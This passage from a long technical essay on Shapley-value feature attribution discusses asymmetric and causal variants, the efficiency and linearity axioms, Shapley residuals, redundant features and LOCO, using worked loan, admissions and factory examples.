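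Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. The asymmetric value is larger because it credits sex for the information it gives about marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which sex helps to predict. It measures how much sex reveals about the model's predictions before those other features are known. Like other scores under conditional removal, it doesn't show that the network uses the sex field.

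The proximate version suits a different question. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. They put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once department was known. Gender scored about zero when admission depended only on department and test score, and nonzero when the simulation also included unreported referrals that favoured men.

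### Credit for a cause that the model never reads

Suppose a town has two factories with equal numbers of workers. One closes and all its workers lose their jobs, while everyone at the other keeps theirs. For each worker who applies to a bank, let $x_1 = 1$ if her factory stayed open and $x_2 = 1$ if she has a job. The two features are always equal, and the first causes the second. The bank's model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which does not depend on $x_1$.

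For an applicant with a job, the output is 1 and the average is 1/2. Under conditional removal, knowing either feature settles the output, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The possible scores are:

| Removal rule | Orders of joining | Factory's score | Job's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | both equally | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | both equally | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conditional | cause first | 1/2 | 0 |
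| Conditional | effect first | 0 | 1/2 |

As before, the usual symmetric rule splits the credit equally, while putting the cause first gives all of it to the feature the model ignores.

One reason to credit the factory is that the applicant has a job because it stayed open. A town council that wants more residents to get loans should therefore try to keep factories open. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally irrelevant only if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome. By that standard, the factory is relevant if we imagine changing the factory itself and not just a field on the bank's form. *Causal Shapley Values* also cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to credit or blame the root cause in a sequence of events.

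That paper gives a real-data example from a model of bicycle rentals. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, each had a temperature of about 13°C and a prediction of just over 6,000 rentals. That temperature is cool for October and warm for December, but marginal removal gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season, which influences the temperature. This case is less extreme than the factory example because the rental model could use the season as an input.

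*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) offers a way to make sense of crediting a feature the model never reads. It draws a boundary around whatever one chooses to call "the model". If the boundary contains only the bank's software, the factory should score zero. If it also contains the process by which factory closures put people out of work, the factory is the input to this larger system and should score the full 1/2.

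An auditor usually has to assess the bank's software, and the cause-first scores would be misleading about both features. They give credit to the factory, which the model doesn't use, and none to the job, which alone determines the output. Wang and colleagues similarly object to giving an immediate cause a score of zero, because changing it would still change the prediction.

Like do-SHAP, the method also depends on correct causal information, and Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert check it first.

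Even with correct causal knowledge, the method may give credit to a feature that has no effect. Suppose a recession had closed the factory and separately cost its workers their jobs, so that keeping the factory open would have saved no jobs. Neither feature would then cause the other, so the method would weight both orders equally, and the factory would still score 1/4. *Causal Shapley Values* attributes this to conditional removal, which can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. Causal removal would give the factory 0, even with the ordinary Shapley weights. The paper therefore argues that explanations can account for causes without giving up symmetry, though it allows that causes-first orders may be preferable when events have a clear order in time.

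### Interactions go to the feature that joins last

Putting causes first was meant to favour root causes, and it can, because a feature that joins early gets the credit for information it shares with later ones. But if two features affect the output only in combination, the one that joins last gets the credit, so putting causes first works against them.

*Causal Shapley Values* illustrates this with a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, equals 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output stays at 1/2 when only one feature is known. When the model returns 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. Suppose we then declare that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ in the causal order, but with an influence of zero strength. The model and the data are unchanged, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

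*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) finds the same problem with continuous features. It measures how much of the target's variance each feature explains when it joins. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $X_1$ join first.

For the target $X_1X_2$, the first feature gets nothing, because the average of the product is zero whatever value $X_1$ takes. For $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$, the total variance is 128. Knowing $X_1$ explains 32 of it, and adding $X_2$ explains the remaining 96, so the second feature gets three times as much credit as the first. The two features are interchangeable in both formulas, and averaging over both orders would give them equal shares.

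Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes. They suggest using them with generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature and so leave out most such interactions. They prove that the method behaves as intended for these models under certain conditions. However, these models are less flexible and may predict less well, and the suggestion doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

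Users now often have to choose the method themselves. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user supplies a full or partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, states which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

Wang and colleagues give credit to the links in a causal diagram instead of to the features, so they don't have to choose between a cause and its effect. In the factory example, the link from factory to job gets 1/2, the link from job to output gets 1/2, and any direct link from factory to output gets 0. An auditor can see from the last two scores that the model uses only the job, and the council can see from the first that the job depended on the factory. The scores of the links that cross any boundary between causes and output add up to 1/2, but the scores of all the links in the diagram do not. The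 method also needs a complete causal diagram of the features, which is much more than asymmetric values require.

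## The efficiency axiom: what is lost when scores must add up

For a prediction, the efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output with every feature removed. This total depends on the removal rule. On the scorecard with a job and a home, it was 2 points under baseline removal and 1.1 under marginal removal.

The 1.1 is the distance from an average of 0.9, which no applicant can score because the scorecard gives only whole points. Kumar and colleagues note that the average may therefore be an outcome nobody expected. They also show that a correct total can mislead someone who wants to act on it. Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and returns $2 - (x-1)^2$. Its average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, and efficiency attributes all of it to $x$. The positive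 score might encourage that person to raise $x$ further, but any change would lower the output.

### Three models with the same scores

Compare three models of two yes-or-no features. One returns 1 if both features equal 1 (AND), one returns 1 if at least one does (OR), and one returns the average of the two. With an input of $(1,1)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$, baseline removal gives:

| Model | $v$(none) | $v$(one feature) | $v$(both) | Adds if it joins first | Adds if it joins second | Each feature's score |
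|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If these were three banks' approval rules, the scores for an applicant with a salary and a guarantor would be the same at all three. But if she lost the guarantor, she would lose the loan at the first bank, nothing at the second, and half a point at the third.

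Efficiency and symmetry together force this result. The total is 1 in each game, and the two features are symmetric, so each must get half. Without efficiency, a rule could give weight $w$ to a feature's contribution when it joins first and $1-w$ to its contribution when it joins second. Each feature would then score $1-w$ in the AND model, $w$ in the OR model and 1/2 in the average. These scores differ across all three models for any $w$ other than 1/2, but they add up to 1 in every model only when $w = 1/2$.

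A model that multiplies its features behaves like AND. Kumar and colleagues show that if the features are independent and each has an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each feature scores 1/2. Yet adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

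A feature's contributions can also cancel out. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes an admissions model that uses only gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1 with an average of 0. The model returns $g + d - 2gd$ and admits applicants whose result is above 0. A woman ($g = 1$) who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. The average output is also 0, so her scores must add up to 0. Gender contributes 1 when it is added before department and −1 when it is added after, which averages to 0. The same is true of department, so both scores are 0 and give no sign of the discrimination.

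### Measuring what the scores leave out

Shapley residuals measure how far a feature's contributions are from being constant. To define them, Kumar and colleagues draw each coalition as a point and connect two points with an edge if they differ by one feature. Two features make a square and three make a cube. Each edge carries the marginal contribution of the feature that joins along it. The residual of feature $i$ then takes three steps:

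1. Keep the numbers on the edges where feature $i$ joins, and set all the others to zero. Call the result $\nabla_i v$.
2. Find the game $v_i$ whose own marginal contributions, $\nabla v_i$, come closest to these numbers in total squared difference. By a theorem of Stern and Tettenhorst, the full coalition's worth in $v_i$ is feature $i$'s Shapley value.
3. Subtract to get the residual, $r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$, which has one number for each edge.

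If a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, some game fits its edges exactly and the residual is zero. This happens for both features in the average model. In the AND model, the closest game for $x_1$ is worth 1/4 with $x_1$ alone, −1/4 with $x_2$ alone and 1/2 with both. Its error on each of the four edges is 1/4 or −1/4, so the residual has length 1/2. The OR model gives the same errors with opposite signs.

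The length therefore distinguishes the average from AND and OR, but telling AND from OR requires the signs. Kumar and colleagues report only a scaled length in their experiments, so readers can tell that the score leaves something out but not what it is.

In one experiment, a decision tree predicted whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. Its average output was 0.24. For one record, the expected output was 0.25 given only the hour and 0.40 given only the light level, but the prediction from both was 0.01. Light therefore contributed 0.16 when added first and −0.24 when added second, and its score was the average, −0.04. Someone who saw only that score would probably conclude that the light level hardly mattered, but the large residual shows that it did.

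Residuals can also be computed for a group of features. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ and an input of $(1,1,1)$, all three features score 1 if they are independent with mean 0. The residual is zero for $x_1$ but nonzero for $x_2$ and for $x_3$. It is zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a group, so these two interact only with each other. When features are removed by conditioning, correlation between them can produce a nonzero residual even in a linear model.

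The exact calculation has to evaluate every coalition, which limits it to 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and that users may find them as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

*Interaction indices* are a more direct reply to the problem, because they give scores to sets of features as well as to single ones. The Shapley–Taylor index, for instance, lets the user choose the largest size of set to score. With pairs allowed, the three models look quite different:

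| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Interactions are lost because single-feature scores must make up the whole total, not because of efficiency alone, since each row still adds up to 1. Scoring pairs as well makes the explanation longer, since thirty features have 435 pairs. If the user also allows sets of three, the score for a pair reflects only how the two features behave without any others. Kumar and colleagues show that this score can be zero for two features that interact once a third is present.

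### Copies of a feature

Redundant features raise a different problem. Suppose $n$ identical features each carry all the available information, so that $v(S) = 1$ for every coalition except the empty one. Each feature then gets:

| Rule | 1 feature | 2 features | 4 features | $n$ features ($n \geq 2$) | Total for 4 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $1/n$ | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 1/2 |
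| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Leave-one-out is the drop in worth when a feature is removed from the full set. It is zero here because the other copies carry the same information, which is useful to someone who wants a shorter list of features. The largest marginal contribution is 1 because each copy is fully informative by itself, which matters more to someone looking for anything related to the outcome. The Shapley value measures neither quantity. It divides the single unit of information equally among the copies, as efficiency and symmetry require.

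The table applies if the method retrains the model for each coalition or uses conditional removal. Under marginal removal, the scores depend on which copies the model uses.

Adding a single copy of a feature can change a ranking. Suppose annual income improves the accuracy of a bank's model by 3 percentage points and length of employment improves it by 2, with no interaction, so their Shapley values are 3 and 2. If the bank then adds monthly income, which carries the same information as annual income, the two income features score 1.5 each. Length of employment still scores 2 and now ranks first.

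Adding a copy of a feature can also change the other features' scores. In an accuracy game where features A and B are worth 1 together and nothing apart, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding a copy of B raises A's score to 2/3 and leaves B and its copy with 1/6 each, or 1/3 between them. Under the Banzhaf value, B and its copy get 1/4 each, which adds up to B's original 1/2. This follows from 2-efficiency, the condition on merging two players. But A's Banzhaf value still changes, rising from 1/2 to 3/4.

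*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from science in which an outcome occurs if $f_1$ is present together with at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. A coalition's worth is its mutual information with the outcome, which is the number of bits by which its features reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 each for $f_2$ and $f_3$. When three copies of $f_1$ are added, the four identical features score 0.15 each, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 each and become the top two.

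A scientist who suspected that one biological mechanism caused a disease might well measure many proteins connected with that mechanism. The more of these proteins the study included, the less important each would appear.

### Importance without a fixed total

Some statisticians regard this sharing of credit as an advantage. Williamson and Feng argued in 2020 that Shapley values deal with correlation because they give two equally informative copies of a feature the same positive score, whereas earlier measures would give both zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, accept this description but doubt that sharing credit solves the problem of correlation.

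They study global importance, meaning how much a feature helps to predict an outcome $Y$ across a population. Their main comparison is with LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), a form of leave-one-out that measures the increase in squared error when a feature is unavailable:

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. If a coalition's worth is how much it reduces squared error, every marginal contribution is a LOCO score in some smaller model, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these scores. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses the same identity, but it uses Shapley values only as a benchmark and focuses on measures whose values and error margins are easier to compute.

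Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the scores of $X_1$ in four simple cases. With ten features, each with a variance of 1, the results are:

| How the outcome arises (plus noise) | Features | LOCO | Shapley | Decorrelated LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = X_1$ | independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y = X_1$ | identical | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $Y = X_2 + \dots + X_{10}$ | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y = X_2 + \dots + X_{10}$ | identical | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

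In the second row, both LOCO and Shapley make $X_1$ look unimportant although it alone produces the outcome. In the last row, the Shapley value gives it a high score although it plays no part. (The paper's formula for this last score would give 100. That can't be right, because the features together explain a variance of only 81, and ten identical features must share it equally.)

Verdinelli and Wasserman object to the axioms themselves. They see no reason to care how a feature performs in the smaller models that enter the average, since most of those models predict badly. They also don't see why importance should add up, especially when features interact. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. A LOCO score is easier to interpret because it measures the increase in prediction error when a feature is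 left out.

They propose three axioms of their own:

- **Functional dependence.** A feature's importance is zero exactly when $\mu(x)$ does not depend on it.
- **Correlation-free.** Importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- **Linear agreement.** If $\mu(x) = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, the importance of feature $j$ is $\beta_j^2$.

None of these involves a total. The decorrelated LOCO in the table satisfies all three. It is the LOCO score that the feature would have if it were independent of the others, divided by the feature's variance. Estimating it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur, a weakness it shares with marginal removal. If the features are identical, the data contain no information about this score, so the 1 and the 0 in the table are correct only in theory. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations,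 where one feature was nearly a function of another, the estimate was much too low.

"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" calls the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommends a simpler measure, which divides the ordinary LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This gives $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model, but correlation can still distort it in other models.

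Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, question whether importance should always be unaffected by correlation between features. A house's floor area and number of rooms provide overlapping information, so someone interested in what each adds to a price prediction may want both to score lower than the neighbourhood, which provides separate information. The paper proposes a single *minimal axiom*, under which a feature's importance is zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

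Shapley values under conditional removal fail the axiom that a feature should score zero if the outcome does not depend on it. In a test with two features correlated at 0.6, the outcome depended on only one, but the other still received a positive score. In theory, its share is 18% of the explained variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the version with marginal removal is suitable for this purpose. That version also satisfies efficiency, so the failure here comes from the removal rule rather than the requirement that scores add up.

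The minimal axiom doesn't solve the problem of duplicate features. If two features are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so both would have to score zero even if the pair were indispensable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they advise users to remove duplicates first.

### Choosing features by their scores

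Many people select features by ranking them by Shapley value, keeping the top few and discarding the rest. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue that the axioms do not guarantee that this will work, and in some cases favour the wrong features.

One objection to efficiency is that it makes the scores add up to the worth of the full feature set, even when nobody intends to use a model with all the features. This can happen in feature selection, where measures often penalise a model for each extra feature, so a smaller set may be worth more than the full one.

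Two toy games illustrate other difficulties. In the *taxicab* game, three passengers live along one road, and the fare depends only on who lives farthest away. Any ride with player 3 costs 10, a ride with player 2 but not player 3 costs 7, and a ride with only player 1 costs 3. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. This splits the fare sensibly, but if the players are features, player 3 alone is worth as much as all three, and the other two add nothing once it is included.

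In the *secret-holder* game, player 1 is worth nothing alone but raises any team to the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone, and still worth 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. Someone who keeps the two features with the highest Shapley values, players 2 and 3, gets a model worth 7, although player 1 with either of the others would give 10.

Players 2 and 3 are copies of each other in this game, so the best pair needs only one of them. A ranking that treats them equally can show this only if it puts player 1 first. Giving up efficiency is not enough to ensure that. The Banzhaf values are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, and the largest marginal contributions are 3, 10 and 10, so both put player 1 last. Leave-one-out scores of 3, 0 and 0 do put player 1 first, but they don't show that one of the other two must stay.

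Fryer and colleagues then looked for the same problems in simulated data. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of three features plus noise, and a fourth feature, $Z$, was the same sum with different noise. $Z$ adds no information about the outcome once the three original features are known. When the payoff was the share of variance explained, $Z$ scored 0.26 and the others 0.16 each. $Z$ also had the highest mean absolute SHAP score in a model trained on a million rows, at 1.4 against 1.1 for the others. Keeping only the top three features would therefore have dropped one that produced the outcome.

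SAGE, a global method that divides the reduction in a model's loss among its features, gave $Z$ a score of 1 and the others 4 each. It also ranked the features correctly in a second simulation where SHAP did not. But in a simulated version of the secret-holder game, both methods ranked the secret holder last, even though it was in both of the best pairs.

SHAP thus failed in all three comparisons and SAGE in one. Both divide their payoffs by Shapley's formula, so the difference came from the choice of game. Fryer and colleagues designed these small simulations to expose problems, so the results don't show how often selection goes wrong in practice. They do support the warning against "magical thinking" about axioms that sound favourable and fair.

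### Two rules that give up efficiency

Catav and colleagues designed their measure for scientists who use a model to learn about the world, for example to find out which genes are related to a disease. Two highly correlated genes contain the same information about the disease, so in their view both should get a high score. But an engineer who wants to understand a particular model would care only about the gene that the model uses.

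Their measure applies to games where adding features never lowers the worth. It has three axioms:

1. **Marginal contribution.** A feature's importance is at least its leave-one-out score, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$.
2. **Elimination.** Dropping other features from the study can't raise a feature's importance.
3. **Minimalism.** The importance is the smallest that satisfies the other two axioms.

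Only one rule satisfies them:

$$I_i(v) = \max_{S} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For any coalition $S$, consider the smaller study that keeps only $i$ and the features in $S$. The leave-one-out score of $i$ in this study is its marginal contribution to $S$, so its importance there is at least that much. By the elimination axiom, its importance in the full study can't be lower. This holds for every $S$, so the importance of $i$ is at least its largest marginal contribution, and minimalism makes the two equal.

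The measure still gives null features zero and symmetric features equal scores. In the example with the three causes, $f_1$ scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.25 each, however many copies of $f_1$ the scientist adds. But the scores no longer add up to the 0.95 bits that the features provide together. They add up to 1.25 bits before any copying, and each copy adds another 0.75. The measure also gives the same scores for AND and OR, because each feature's largest contribution is 1 in both.

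A maximum is harder to estimate reliably than an average. If the coalition values come from limited data, the largest contribution may be the one with the largest error. The marginal contribution axiom is also disputed. Suppose a scanner's reading depends on a patient's disease and the room temperature. The temperature is unrelated to the disease, but it helps to correct the reading and so improves the diagnosis. The axiom therefore requires a positive score for temperature. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the axiom for this kind of reason and reserves importance for features with a suitable causal connection to the outcome.

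*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) gives up efficiency when explaining single predictions. It groups a feature's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition the feature joins. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, as efficiency requires. Kwon and Zou consider this a poor choice if contributions at some sizes are more informative than at others, so WeightedSHAP learns the weights from data. They add that a fixed total is not essential because many users only want a ranking, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

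To judge a ranking, they reveal the features one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and compare the model's expected output with its actual prediction at each step. The sum of the errors is the AUP (area under the prediction recovery error curve), where lower is better. They calculated it for linear models with two correlated features and found that the Shapley value ranked the wrong feature first for some inputs. The range of such inputs grew with the correlation. With 100 equally correlated features, the Shapley ranking was again not the best available.

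These failures depend on accepting the AUP as the standard. In one of their models, $1.5x_1 + x_2$, with a correlation of 0.6 and an input of $(1, -2)$, the prediction is −0.5. Given only $x_1$, the expected output is 2.1, an error of 2.6. Given only $x_2$, it is −3.8, an error of 3.3. The AUP therefore ranks $x_1$ first, while the Shapley values, 2.7 and −3.2, rank $x_2$ first by absolute value. But with neither feature known, the expected output is 0, an error of 0.5. Each feature alone moves the expected output further from the prediction, so it isn't obvious that the feature that moves it less should count as more influential.

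Kwon and Zou report that, on several real datasets, the features WeightedSHAP ranked highest recovered the model's predictions better than those the Shapley value ranked highest. This is useful evidence for anyone who wants a short list of features that nearly determines a prediction, but weaker evidence that the scores are better explanations in general. WeightedSHAP searches over a set of weights that includes the Shapley value's equal weights, so it has an advantage over a fixed rule.

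### The case for keeping efficiency

Efficiency ensures that the Shapley values fully account for the difference between the model's output and a reference output, in the model's own units. In the original loan example, they add up to 0.35, the amount by which the applicant's score exceeded the reference score. The leave-one-out scores and the largest marginal contributions each add up to 0.45, which is more than the actual difference.

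Efficiency partly answers Verdinelli and Wasserman's question about a score of 7.2. The score is 7.2 units of the model's output, or of whatever else the game measures, out of a known total. Kumar and colleagues similarly describe the scores as a set of answers to why the model returned this output rather than the average. An applicant couldn't tell from a ranking alone whether the top feature accounts for most of her result or almost none of it. Efficiency also makes the list harder to edit, because a bank that has to publish the total can't omit a feature with a large score without leaving a visible gap.

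Rescaling another rule's scores until they add up can violate the dummy axiom. Suppose one feature always adds 1, and three others together add 1 only when all three are present. The Banzhaf values are 1 for the first feature and 1/4 for each of the others, for a total of 1.75, but the four features together are worth 2. Multiplying every score by 8/7 corrects the total but gives the first feature 1.14, although it adds exactly 1 to every coalition.

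If no features interact in the game, requiring efficiency has no drawback. Each feature adds a fixed amount to every coalition it joins, so any weighted average of its contributions equals that amount, and the scores add up even without the axiom. Efficiency has a drawback only when a feature's contributions vary across coalitions. Combining it with linearity has a further drawback, which is the subject of an impossibility theorem discussed under the linearity axiom.

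A user who needs scores that add up to the total can keep the Shapley values and also report each feature's contribution when it joins first and when it joins last. This takes only about two evaluations of the game per feature. The two numbers would be 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, and 1 and −1 for gender in the admissions model. For a feature with an exact copy, the contribution when it joins last would be 0. The user could then see that a low Shapley value may be due to credit shared with the copy and not to a lack of information.

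## The linearity axiom: which sums it covers and what it costs

The linearity axiom requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of their scores in those two. Banks seldom add games, but they often add models, for example by averaging their outputs. The scores then add up only if adding the models also adds their games, which the axiom does not guarantee.

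### When adding models adds their games

Take two models $f$ and $g$ and one applicant. Under baseline removal, the model $f + g$ returns $f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) + g(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ for each coalition, so its game is the sum of the two games. The same is true under marginal and conditional removal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In general, both the removal rule and the behaviour mapping have to be linear. The model's output meets the second condition, so with any of these three rules

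$$\phi_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\,\phi_i(f) + \beta\,\phi_i(g).$$

Suppose a bank averages the scorecard $x_1 + x_1x_2$ (one point for a job, and another for a home if there is also a job) with a second one, $2x_2$, which gives two points for a home. For an applicant with both and a baseline of neither, the games are:

| Model | $v$(none) | $v$(job) | $v$(home) | $v$(both) | Job's score | Home's score |
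|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Each score in the last row is the average of the scores above it. TreeSHAP uses this property to explain random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient-boosted models, which add them up. It can compute feature scores for each tree separately and then combine them.

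Linearity applies to an average of models only if they share the same reference data and list of features, and their outputs are averaged. It doesn't apply if three models vote and the majority decides. Suppose two of the models approve anyone with a job and the third approves anyone with a home. The majority decision then depends only on the job, so the job scores 1 and the home scores 0. Averaging the three models' scores would give the job 2/3 and the home 1/3.

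With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the scores for an averaged ensemble are the averages of its trees' scores, but they depend on how the trees are built. In the scorecard example, the job scored 0.95 and the home 0.15 with one tree, and 0.5 and 0.6 with the other, equivalent tree. An ensemble that averages the two returns the same output as either tree alone, but the job now scores 0.725 and the home 0.375.

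When features are correlated, equally good models can rank them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proposes averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models to address this. By linearity, if the models share their reference data, these averages are the scores of the averaged model. A bank that publishes the averages but runs only one of the models would therefore be publishing scores for a model it doesn't use.

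Linearity also covers sums over data. Merrick and Taly used it to show that marginal scores are averages of baseline scores. If a global game averages the loss over a dataset, each feature's global score is the average of its scores for the individual rows. Many summaries of SHAP results average absolute scores instead, which the axiom does not cover. A feature that scores 1 for one applicant and −1 for another has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 1.

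### Variance and loss

Gevaert and Saeys list fifteen methods based on the Shapley value. Nine explain the model's output, five explain a loss and one explains the variance of the output. For the six that explain a loss or the variance, the game for the sum of two models is generally not the sum of their games.

Consider the models $f = x_1$ and $g = -x_1$, where $x_1$ has a variance of 1, and let the game measure how much of the output's variance the known features explain. Each model has a variance of 1, so $x_1$ scores 1 in both. But $f + g$ returns 0 for everyone, so $x_1$ scores 0 there instead of 2. The reason is that

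$$\mathrm{Var}(f + g) = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(g) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, g),$$

and here the covariance is −1. Multiplying a model by a constant causes a similar problem. If the bank doubles every output, the variance scores become four times as large.

The linearity axiom still holds. Adding the two variance games gives a game in which $x_1$ scores 2, but that game isn't the variance game of $f + g$. A score of 0 for $f + g$ is also the sensible answer, because the combined model doesn't depend on $x_1$.

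Losses can produce the opposite result. Suppose an applicant has $x_1 = 1$, the baseline is 0, and the correct answer is 1. The bank averages two models, one that returns $2x_1$ and one that always returns 0. Adding $x_1$ changes the first model's prediction from 0 to 2, which is equally far from 1, so under squared loss $x_1$ scores 0. It also scores 0 for the second model. But it changes the averaged prediction from 0 to 1, the correct answer, so it scores 1 for the average.

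### A change of scale

Many classifiers first compute log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert them to a probability $p$. The conversion follows a curve, so it doesn't preserve sums. Suppose a model's log-odds of repayment are $2 + 3x_1 - 2x_2$, the applicant is at $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$:

| Scale | $v$(none) | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v$(both) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
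|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| probability | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.28 | −0.21 |

In log-odds, each feature adds a fixed amount. In probability, $x_1$ adds 0.11 if it joins first, because the probability is already close to 1, but 0.45 if it joins after $x_2$. The two features therefore interact in probability but not in log-odds.

With more features, the change of scale can alter the ranking. Suppose the log-odds are $-3 + 2x_1 - 2.2x_2 + 6x_3$, the applicant is at $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is all zeros. In log-odds, $x_2$ has a larger effect than $x_1$ (−2.2 against 2), but in probability its effect is smaller (−0.11 against 0.17). Both sets of scores are exact Shapley values, so the bank needs to state which scale it used. If a gradient-boosted classifier adds up its trees in log-odds, the trees' scores can be added on that scale, but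 converting each tree's output to a probability first and adding those scores would give the wrong result.

### Does a sum of games mean anything?

The uniqueness proof relies on linearity to break a game into unanimity games. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games "is not especially meaningful". They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

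One of their examples, taken from the philosophy of explanation, shows how artificial the pieces can be. A beetle's wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Suppose a beetle at such a temperature has both, and the baseline has neither the temperature nor the mutations. The linearity axiom lets us split this game into three unanimity games: the temperature with the first mutation, plus the temperature with the second, minus all three together. No real beetle corresponds to the subtracted game. The temperature then scores $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and each mutation scores $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

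People would tend to explain the long wings by the temperature, the only necessary cause. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among all three causes conflicts with how people explain things. The Shapley values do rank the temperature first, though, so they conflict with people's explanations only by giving the mutations a share.

Kumar and colleagues also accept that linearity is needed for meaningful scores in additive models. Without it, a rule could give null features zero and divide the total equally among the others. In a linear model, every feature whose value differed from its average would then get the same score, regardless of its weight, whereas the Shapley value reflects both the weight and the distance from the average. But as noted earlier, the Shapley value itself can split the output equally when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues consider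 this as uninformative as an equal split in a linear model for someone who wants to know which change would alter the prediction most.

In practice, linearity makes scores easier to compute and compare. Every score is a fixed weighted sum of the game's values, so software can compute scores for each tree or reference applicant separately and add the results. Subtracting one model's scores from another's also gives the Shapley values of the difference between the two models. In the original loan example, income scored 0.25 and the postcode 0.10. If a revised model gives them 0.20 and −0.05, the scores change by −0.05 and −0.15. These changes add up to −0.20, which is the full change in the applicant's lead over the reference score.

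*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. It starts with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded set of inputs, so a linear method can build the model's scores from the scores of the indicator functions. This is a good reason to want linearity, but it doesn't show that a user can learn anything useful about the whole model from those scores.

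Replacing linearity with a more natural axiom, such as Young's strong monotonicity, does not help either. The result is still the Shapley value, which is linear even when linearity is not assumed.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

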